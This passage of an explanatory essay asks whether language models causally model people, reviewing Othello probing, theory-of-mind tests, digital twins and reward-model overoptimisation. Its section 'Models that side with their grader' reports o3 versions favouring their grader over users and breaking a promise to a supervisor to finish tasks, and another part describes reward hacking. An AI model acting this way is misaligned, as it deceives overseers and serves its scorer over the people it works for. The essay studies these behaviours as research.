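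They illustrated this with a simple maze in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent is told whether its goal is at the upper or the lower end, but in some episodes the controls for up and down are swapped, and nothing in the corridor reveals this. An agent without memory reached its goal 19 percent of the time. Committing to one arm would have succeeded 50 percent of the time, but training on both situations taught the agent conflicting responses, and it often failed to commit to either arm. Agents with memory succeeded between 75 and 88 percent of the time. When these agents first reached the fork, a classifier reading their internal states did no better than chance at detecting whether the controls were swapped. Once they had tried an arm and come back, it was right at least 97 percent of the time.

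A reader of messages faces the same problem when two candidates' messages end with the same sentence but need different replies. The reader has to use something from earlier in the text to tell them apart. A transformer can look back at the earlier words, so it doesn't need a compact idea of what each candidate wants. In the maze, the most successful agent with a memory just kept its last few observations and actions.

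### Why ordinary text is a weaker test

Low average error on ordinary text doesn't meet the conditions of these theorems, because an average can be low despite large errors in rare cases. Suppose that one word in 10,000 depends on a causal fact that a predictor has wrong, and that the mistake adds three bits to its loss on each of these words. Its average loss rises by only 0.0003 bits per word, so training puts little pressure on the predictor to correct the mistake. But if the firm then changes its offers so that this fact matters every time, the predictor will be wrong every time.

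If the manager kept taking questions, records of a million more candidates would still not show which explanation of the refusals is right. Richens and Everitt make the same point about any system that learns to predict labels from features. Without further assumptions, the system can't determine from its examples whether the features cause the labels or the reverse.

Text contains more than records of behaviour. People write about experiments, explain why they turned jobs down, and describe what happened when somebody made a better offer. A text predictor can learn a lot about causes from this, and the theorems don't rule it out. Companies also train chat assistants on many tasks after the text prediction stage, which brings them nearer to the agents in the theorems. But nobody has shown that this training covers changes to every hidden variable in people's lives. Experiments are therefore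 needed to find out whether a particular system has a causal model of people, and how complete that model is.

### The Othello network

The best-studied case is the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, without the board or the rules. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board rather than on any simple feature of the previous move.

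The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time. Li and colleagues then trained another copy without any games that opened on C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on test games was still only 0.02 percent, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

To find out whether the network kept track of the Othello board, researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict something from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The best probe misread 1.7 percent of squares. The same kind of probe misread about 26 percent in an untrained network, so most of the information came from the network's training, not the probe. Beckmann and Queloz compare the network to a crow that hears an Othello game through a window, starts calling out legal moves, and turns out to have laid out seeds in the pattern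 of the board.

Li and colleagues' probes had to be nonlinear because they classified each disc as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of activations was enough if the probe classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Coding discs this way lets the network use the same machinery to predict both players' moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

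A probe might recover the board from the network's activations even if the network doesn't use it, so Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no real game could produce, which would be hard to explain if the network had only learned which moves tend to follow which.

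Jennifer Lin and colleagues then reported in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) that the network seems to work out the board using many local rules. One rule is roughly that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, for instance when one of those discs belongs to the player about to move, and later layers correct the mistake. Some neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone, which is useful because corners are rarely legal moves early on.

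The network also uses rules to get from the board to the legal moves. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and found neurons that detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) could describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well with short rules about the board. When they replaced such neurons with the rules, the network still predicted legal moves well. Switching off the neurons for a pattern reduced the probability of a move mainly where that pattern made it legal. The effect was often small, so the network must have other ways of finding the same moves.

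These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because the network uses some rules to work out the board from the moves and others to work out the legal moves from the board. Lin and colleagues thought that the network had probably not learned a single concise procedure. One commenter on the post replied that such a procedure may be hard to distinguish from a collection of separate rules in a system that does everything in parallel. An ordinary program for checking legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, the commenter argued, and if it did them all at once they would look like a heap of unrelated rules. Another commenter noted that working out the board move by move can take 60 steps, while the network has eight layers, so it has to take shortcuts.

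The training games matter more than the number of rules. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 110,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17 percent of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes later tests of such a network by Vafa and colleagues. When two openings led to the same board, the network could treat a move as legal after one and illegal after the other. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones led it to produce mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games didn't have this problem.

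Random games are a kind of experiment because they include moves that no good player would make, so a network can't rely only on which moves usually follow others in sensible play. The network trained on championship games also had far fewer games to learn from, which may explain part of the difference. But written language resembles championship games in that people nearly always choose their words for a purpose.

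Even the better network gave more probability to illegal moves as the game went on. Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gave to all illegal moves, rather than checking only its top prediction, and the total reached 7.1 percent near the end.

### Sums and orbits

Large language models also appear to do arithmetic by combining many simple rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues studied models including Llama 3 8B and found that a small share of their neurons did most of the arithmetic. Each responded to a simple condition, such as the answer falling within a certain range or having a certain remainder. No single neuron finds the answer, but one that favours numbers in the nineties and another that favours numbers ending in 5 together pick out 95. Beckmann and Queloz describe a similar method that Claude 3.5 uses to add 36 and 59.

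A network like this has no single intermediate result comparable to the Othello board, and it combines the results of its rules only in the answer. It can still get sums right that it never saw in training, because they combine familiar conditions in new ways. But nobody could correct a mistake in one place and expect every related sum to come out right.

The planets are a harder test, because a model can predict their paths accurately without representing the correct causes. Kepler described the paths as ellipses, which is enough to predict where the planets will be. Newton explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law covers falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted the paths very accurately. To see how it would extrapolate, they then gave it a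 little more training on a new task, predicting the forces. A network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should have learned this easily, but the transformer's predicted forces followed a formula that made no physical sense.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and investigates which inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) lead a transformer to one kind of model or the other. The orbit network had evidently learned something that worked for orbits, just as a program could predict refusals from wording without learning what makes people refuse.

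### User attributes inside language models

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a 13-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA 2 during a conversation. When they pushed the activations towards a different value for an attribute, the model changed its answers to suit the new kind of user, although the conversation stayed the same. They also displayed the inferred attributes next to the chat so that users could see and correct them.

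These attributes work like the shared variable that reduced the number of links in the earlier example, because one estimate of the user's education affects answers on many subjects. If a model linked each cue separately to each answer, it would have no such estimate to edit.

The shared variable can be a stereotype, though. Neplenbroek and colleagues, in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), gave several open models conversations containing stereotypical hints about the user. The models inferred the matching demographic group, and for some groups they kept to that inference even after the user stated a different identity. Pushing the activations towards the stated identity largely corrected this. The models had a shared variable but set its value badly. In a causal model of the person, the statement would have overridden the hints, since a user's statement that she is a woman is far better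 evidence of her gender than her interest in football.

Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B combines examples of a person's answers much as if it were adding up log-odds. They also edited the model's activations to push it directly towards a trait, which had roughly the same effect as changing the odds it started from before it read any examples. So the model can have a variable for the kind of person it is imitating and also set that variable by adding up cues.

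Age and education, like the Big Five traits, are not beliefs or wishes, and they do little to explain why someone turned down a job.

### Tests of belief attribution

Psychologists use short stories to test whether children understand false beliefs, and language models began to pass some of these tests in 2022 and 2023. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Someone who has never seen the bag reads the label, and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 altered versions of these stories. When the bag was transparent, the model still answered that she believed it held chocolate. It had apparently learned how such stories usually go, and did not use the fact that people can see through clear plastic.

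This is a written version of the goggles test, because the alteration changes what the person can see but keeps most of the wording. GPT-3.5 is now old, and newer models probably do better on these exact questions, at least partly because the questions and answers have been online for years. Correct answers to published questions are therefore weak evidence for either causal models or rules of thumb.

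In *SimpleToM* (2024), Gu and colleagues tested whether models can infer what someone believes, and separately whether they can use that to predict what the person will do. In one story, a woman in a supermarket picks up a closed can of crisps that have gone mouldy and walks to the till. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly when asked whether she knew about the mould. When asked whether she would pay for the can or report the mould, it was right only 49.5 percent of the time on stories of this kind. Reminding it of its answer about what she knew helped somewhat. Instructing it to think step by step about the characters' mental states as well raised the figure to 93.5 percent.

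GPT-4o could therefore work out what a person believed and could predict an action from a belief, but it often did not use the belief it had worked out to predict the action unless prompted. A model of a mind includes how beliefs produce behaviour, so GPT-4o had the parts of such a model but did not reliably combine them.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash and colleagues looked inside Llama 3 70B for the mechanism it uses to track beliefs. They gave it short stories in which two characters put drinks into containers and may or may not be able to see each other. The model tagged each character, container and drink with internal markers for their order in the story, and used the markers to look up what a character believed. When one character could see the other, a further marker brought in what the other had done. Swapping markers changed the model's answers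 as this account predicts. This mechanism is much closer to a representation of belief than an estimate of someone's age is, because it depends on what a character could see. However, the stories were very simple, and the questions covered what the characters believed, not what they would do next.

### Mistaking a teenager for an adult

The most recent models still misread people when a familiar cue is misleading. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness with their writers, a man of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The youngest had written the most formal and cautious answer, and the oldest had joked about ice hockey. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Lee also tried telling the models that the answers came from a community-college biology final, or reminding them that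 writers may adapt their style to their audience.

| Model | No context | Told it was an exam | Reminded about audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 69% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 61% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 54% | 84% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 29% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 21% | 18% |

The low scores alone don't show that a language model lacks a causal model of writers. The texts go against the usual pattern of age and style, so a reader who had learned the true statistics could easily get them wrong. There were only three texts, and Lee didn't test people on the same task.

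The effects of context are more informative. Formal writing has at least two causes, the writer's age and the intended reader. Suppose that 10 percent of teenagers and 50 percent of adults write formally when nobody is marking their work. A formal answer then multiplies the odds that the writer is an adult by five, which is 7 decibans of evidence. If 60 percent of teenagers and 75 percent of adults write formally for a teacher, the same answer multiplies the odds by only 1.25, or about 1 deciban. Learning that the answers came from an exam should therefore make a reader less inclined to treat formality as a sign of age.

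Claude Fable 5, the most accurate model without context, did worse when told about the exam. Lee suggests it may have treated the description of the setting as a description of the people, but didn't test this. The reminder about audience clearly helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 got everything right with the reminder, but it was already so accurate that the gain could be chance. These models seem to have learned that people write differently for teachers, but to need prompting to apply it, much as GPT-4o did with the mouldy crisps. The reminder may also have hinted that the obvious answer was wrong.

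When Lee asked for each writer's age without offering any options, even the better models did badly. Claude Fable 5 placed the teenager within about three years of his true age 26 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, did so 33 percent of the time. Much of their success at matching must have come from comparing the three answers with each other.

The models' explanations did not reveal much either. After learning the right answers, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. It was also the least accurate without context, and the most confident. A model can evidently describe a causal mistake in general terms without having the kind of variable that would have prevented it.

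### When many rules amount to a model

A system can be both "a bag of heuristics" and "a model", because the first term describes how it reaches its answers and the second describes what its internal states represent and what it can do with them. The Othello network is an example. Its rules are local and sometimes wrong, but they all contribute to one representation of the board, and changing a disc in that representation changes the predicted moves accordingly. The fact that many small rules maintain this representation is not a good reason to deny that it is a model of the board. The interpreter's idea that the candidate wants her evenings free might also rest on hundreds of habits of reading.

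Feeding a shared variable isn't enough for a real model, though. The championship network's activations also contained a good deal of information about the board, but the network could treat the same board as two different situations depending on the moves that led to it, so its variable still partly reflected that history. A reader with a real model of the candidate's wish should expect the same behaviour from her whether she mentioned her evenings in a message, on the phone or through a friend, unless the reader learns something more about her from the difference.

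A causal model also has to combine its variables correctly when circumstances change. If the firm tells the candidate that the late work will last only a month, her wish for free evenings stays the same but her belief about the job changes, and every prediction that depends on that belief should change too. In the theorems of Richens and colleagues, this is a matter of degree, and an agent that handles only some changes well may have learned only some of the causes.

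By these standards, language models have models of some things about people and rules of thumb for others. There is good evidence that they have shared variables for simple attributes such as education, and Llama 3 70B had one for what characters in a simple story believe. The evidence is much weaker that these variables are connected to behaviour in the way a causal model requires. GPT-4o often failed to infer an action from a belief, and Claude Fable 5 became less accurate when given a fact that should have helped. None of these studies changed a model's representation of a real user's beliefs and then checked whether its predictions of that user's behaviour changed correctly across many new situations. That experiment would come closest to testing whether a language model had modelled the candidate or only her message.

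## What happens when predicted approval is used to choose actions

A forecast that is right for the wrong reasons does little harm if the manager only wants to know what the candidate will do. The reasons matter more when a program uses its forecasts to decide how to act. Designers of AI systems can't write down everything people value, so one proposal is to use a text predictor instead. The system describes each action it could take, the predictor estimates how much people would approve of it, and the system takes the action with the highest estimate.

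AI companies already use a version of predicted approval to train their assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a language model called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The company then trains its assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Whether this works depends on how well the predictions match people's preferences, and on whether they still match once a system is searching for the highest-scoring answers.

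### Predicted moral judgments

On familiar cases, a model's predictions can match people's judgments very closely. In a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-3.5 rated 464 moral scenarios, ranging from yelling at a server to injuring someone, and its ratings correlated at .95 with people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) altered the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by changing a few letters or words in each. The table gives average ratings for four of them, with negative numbers for immoral acts.

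| Original act, with the change in brackets | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him (to shave him) | −2.9 (0.5) | −3.9 (−3.8) |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbor (an elderly mosquito) | −2.4 (1.2) | −3.5 (−3.3) |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself (food for one's children) | 2.6 (−0.3) | 3.7 (3.8) |
| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand to gain information (taking his hand) | −2.3 (−1.2) | −3.9 (−2.6) |

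GPT-4o-mini adjusted about as much as people did in the last case and hardly at all in the others. It is a small model from 2024, and newer ones would probably account for the mosquito. But its mistakes are those you would expect from a system that relies on words that usually accompany wrongdoing, and the correlation of .95 did not reveal them.

A model can also match people's moral verdict while attributing different motives to the person being judged. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it. Five models and two groups of people (125 and 742 participants) rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales. In the smaller group, people rated the physician's character 1.23 points higher for reporting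 than for silence, and every model's rating also rose. People's ratings of the physician's desire to help others barely differed between the two versions (a change of −0.01), but every model's rating was higher when the physician reported the fraud, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also saw more hostility in the physician who reported, whereas the models' ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently. These models would presumably be worse at predicting approval when people's verdict depended on whether they suspected hostility.

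A model asked for one kind of approval can also give a mixture of two. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that three open-weight models' moral ratings of a set of sentences correlated at .91 to .98 with people's. The same models' ratings of the sentences' grammar also correlated with people's moral ratings, at .37 to .43. The closed-weight models did not mix grammar with morality in this way.

### Simulating particular people

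Average approval is a poor guide where people disagree, and the manager needs to know what this candidate would approve of. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions, and each person also filled in surveys and played games for real money. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the paper) then received one person's material and answered new questions as that person. The table shows how often different methods gave the person's own answer to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

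| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The decision trees learned to combine survey answers and demographic facts without a language model, and they did as well as the best simulation. They had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question they were predicting.

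The simulations relied mostly on what people said in the interviews, not on how they phrased it. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent. Some answers were already in the transcripts in another form, and others had to be inferred. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

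None of this helped with the games, in which participants decided how much money to share or risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) had less success with a similar method in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A digital twin here is a language model that is given a particular person's details and answers as that person. Peng and colleagues gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared twins and people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Random answers scored 0.629, the same model with no personal information scored 0.734, and a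 model with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. The measure is generous because it gives near misses most of the credit. For example, a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 gets 0.833.

Correlations across people are a better measure of whether a twin captures what is distinctive about someone. They averaged 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 with demographic facts alone and 0.08 with no personal information. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing. It likewise warns that a low average error may only mean that a model has learned how people usually score.

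Park and colleagues checked for this problem. Their simulations built from demographic facts agreed more often with a simulation of no particular person (75 percent) than with the actual person (61 percent). Simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed more often with the actual person (73 percent) than with the simulation of no particular person (64 percent). But they used a newer model than Peng and colleagues did, and many of their questions were about attitudes similar to ones the participants had already discussed. The twins answered questions about less familiar subjects, such as algorithms that screen job applicants. Their results may be the better guide, because a system that chooses actions will often have to predict approval of unfamiliar things.

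### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict human choices in general. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained the open model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments where they compared the two. It also predicted better than those models when a game about spaceships became one about magic carpets, and when a game with two options gained a third.

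Critics doubted that Centaur was using the tasks at all. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it could outperform the specialised models even without a task description, apparently because people's choices follow patterns from one to the next. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still predicted the human choices and beat the specialised models on all four. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the earlier choices, Centaur beat the specialised models on two. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, concluded that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

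The instruction to always answer J is a weaker test than it looks. Centaur had to predict what participants did, and the text still showed that they had clearly not been answering J every time, so a good predictor would ignore the instruction. Centaur also predicted less well in all of Liu and Ding's altered conditions, so it had been using some of what they removed.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut explanation more thoroughly with fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. The researchers blanked out what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, but kept the choices and the layout. This erased 75.7 percent of what the models had gained from training and made their predictions worse than chance, so the order of past choices was clearly not enough to predict what participants would do.

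Their other result is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on such a model in new situations. The eight models they could compare most fairly did almost equally well on new participants in familiar experiments, with average losses within 0.028 of one another, but on 18 new experiments the range was 0.244. Only three of the fourteen trained models did better on the new experiments than the best model without the training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which draws on data from 208,021 participants, reports that the further training companies give text predictors makes them match human behaviour less closely. A company that wants to predict approval might therefore do better to use the original text predictor than the assistant made from it.

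### Choosing the best of a thousand

Even a predictor whose errors average zero becomes unreliable when a system uses it to pick the action with the highest score. Suppose a system can choose among 1,000 actions whose true values to people follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictor's score for each action is its true value plus an independent error with the same distribution.

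The highest of 1,000 draws from this distribution averages about 3.24, so a system that chose actions by their true values would get about 3.2 on average. The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the highest score averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6. Value and error have equal variance, so each accounts on average for half of any score. The chosen action therefore has an expected true value of about 2.3, and the predictor overrates it by about 2.3 on average.

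This is a simple case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. The errors averaged zero over all 1,000 actions, but an action can score highest because its value is high or because an error raised its score, and usually both are partly true of the top-scoring action.

More generally, the expected true value of the chosen action is 3.24 times the correlation between score and value, which here is .71. With a correlation of .95, as in the study by Dillion and colleagues, it would be 3.1, close to the 3.24 that a perfect predictor would achieve. Ordinary noise is therefore a modest problem for a good predictor, but rare, huge errors are much worse.

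Suppose instead that the predictor is exactly right about 999 actions in 1,000, but the remaining one has a feature that makes the predictor score it 10 to 1,000 points too high. If any such actions are available, one of them will get the highest score and be chosen, and its true value will be zero on average.

| Number of actions | Chance that none fools the predictor | Expected true value of the chosen action |
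|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | about 0 |

Considering more actions helps at first, but eventually the whole gain is lost. Testing the predictor beforehand might not reveal the problem. There is a 63 percent chance that a random sample of 464 actions would contain none that fools the predictor, in which case it would look perfect.

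*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a general version. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, as with wealth or earthquake damage. Suppose that error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. Then, as the required score keeps rising, the expected value of the actions that meet it falls back to the average for all actions, because an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error. If the error's tail is light enough and there is no limit to how good an action can be, the expected value keeps rising instead.

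Companies usually penalise an assistant for moving too far from its original behaviour, to try to keep it where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues showed that this doesn't solve the problem when the reward model's errors have heavy tails. An assistant can give a wildly overrated answer on rare occasions and behave normally otherwise, which greatly raises its average score but barely increases its measured distance from the original behaviour. The scores of two open reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed, so this may not happen in current systems. But their reassuring results depend on errors being independent of value, which they think is probably false in practice.

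### Cues that merely accompany approval

Errors depend on how the predictor works, and are especially likely when it relies on cues that accompany approval without causing it. Suppose the manager wants to win the candidate back, and a program picks whichever of 1,000 draft offers it predicts she will approve of most. In the firm's past letters, managers who offered good terms also tended to write warmly. Warmth equalled the quality of the terms plus an independent error, and quality and error each had a standard deviation of 1. Picking the warmest of 1,000 such letters would give her terms about 2.3 standard deviations above average.

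Now a text generator writes the drafts, and it varies their warmth without regard to the terms. The warmest draft has average terms, so choosing it gains nothing. The scorer's list was accurate about past letters because the managers who wrote them varied their warmth with the terms, so it no longer applies to drafts from the generator.

A program with a causal model of what the candidate cares about would look at the terms. If its estimate of their value to her also had an independent error with standard deviation 1, it would still gain 2.3 from the generated drafts. It would fall short of 3.2 because it would tend to choose drafts whose terms it overrates. For example, its model might include her wish for free evenings but not her morning trips to take her father to hospital, so it might choose an offer of fixed hours starting at 6 a.m. The causal-model theorems likewise guarantee only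 an approximate model for an agent that chooses imperfectly. A program that models only what makes her approve of a letter could rate a false promise of fixed hours as highly as a true one.

A system that writes its own messages can also push a long sum of weak cues far above the totals that ordinary messages produce. With the earlier 1,000 independent cues, each right for 52.5 percent of writers, a typical message has about 525 cues pointing the right way and 475 pointing the wrong way. The total is about 22 decibans, or odds of 150 to 1. If the system makes all 1,000 cues point the same way, the total is about 435 decibans, or odds of more than 10⁴³ to 1. But nobody has ever written a message of that kind, and the weights came from ordinary messages, so they provide no evidence about it.

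Length is one such cue in real systems. People often prefer longer answers because they contain more, and an assistant can learn to write at length without adding anything useful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) examines methods that train an assistant directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. It reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop performance from declining with too much optimisation, and may have made the decline worse.

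### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring it with people would have taken a very large number of judgments, so they used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and other reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised answers against these imperfect copies and checked what the gold standard made of the results. Its scores rose at first and later fell, even as the copies' scores kept improving. For reinforcement learning, the gain followed this formula:

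gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the system's answers have moved from its original ones. The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the reward model and of its training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. The gain falls to zero when log d = α/β, which is about 2.7 times as far from the starting point as the peak.

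Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data would help. Their gold standard was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and it supplied up to 300,000 comparisons to models with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They tested these on 128 new requests with 8,192 possible answers each, choosing the best of N answers and varying N to find the highest gain. They also proved a ceiling on what any method can achieve when the values of answers follow a bell curve:

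gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true values, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer suits a given request. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a K of about 5.9, so the ceiling is about 3.4 standard deviations, slightly above the 3.2 in the earlier calculation. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, only more comparisons can raise the ceiling, not further optimisation.

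Additional comparisons help very slowly. The best gain in the experiments closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that quantity by only about 40 percent, and doubling it from the same starting point would take around 130 billion. For the smallest model, the plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well, but growth is slow under either formula. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. They compare the process to picking from a series of normally distributed options using noisy comparisons, which is close to the 1,000-action example. The gold standard was again a model, so the results don't show how far any reward model is from actual human approval.

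### Models that side with their grader

An assistant trained against a scoring process for long enough may also learn about the process itself. It could then aim for whatever the process rewards, whether or not users or developers want it. This assistant will behave the same as an honest one as long as the process rewards what users and developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of programming and users who preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these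 preferences. The documents covered users as well because a model that learned only about the grader might reasonably conclude that users wanted the same thing.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was strong on some tests and weak or uncertain on others.

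Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. It did so 9 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late version had already broken the promise close to 87 percent of the time before reading any documents, so the main effect of the documents was to make it more honest when they said the grader rewarded honesty.

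Training that taught models to cheat on their tests made their behaviour depend more on the grader's supposed preference. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, changing that preference shifted one programming habit by an average of 33 percentage points before the training and 86 points after it. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift grew from 2 points to 15.

The late version of o3 did better than the scorer on a what-if test, because changing its beliefs about the grader's wishes changed what it did. It had something closer to a model of a mind than a habit of producing text that looks like what gets approved. This made it less trustworthy, because it put the grader's wishes above those of the people the grader was meant to represent. Højmark and colleagues expect such a model's good behaviour to be least reliable where the grader is mistaken or absent.

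## Why predicting a person does not settle what the person values

Suppose a predictor has none of the weaknesses described so far. It has a full causal model of a person's mind, its predictions are correct for every what-if question, and nobody is searching for actions that fool it. A company that wants to use it to help that person must still decide which predictions show what the person wants.

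A man eats chocolate cake after dinner, and an hour later he says he wishes he hadn't. Perhaps he values his health and chose badly because the cake was within reach. Or perhaps he values cake and chose well, and the regret is a passing mood or a way of talking he picked up from diet magazines. Further observations can fit both accounts. If he orders fruit whenever he has to choose his dessert in the morning, he may be thinking clearly, or he may be failing to imagine how good cake tastes in the evening. An assistant will keep cake out of the house if it accepts the first account and buy more if it accepts the second.

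### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this problem in a general form. They describe a person using a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and weakness of will. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, so better prediction can add nothing. The observer has to find a pair that satisfies:

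planner(reward function) = policy

Any reward function can satisfy this with a suitable planner. For the cake, at least three pairs work.

| Value of eating | Value of refusing | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action he values most | Eats |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the action he values least | Eats |
| 0 | 0 | Eats regardless of what he values | Eats |

Everything a person does in their life can fit very different accounts of what they value. They may want exactly what they do in every situation and never make a mistake, want the opposite and fail every time, or want nothing at all.

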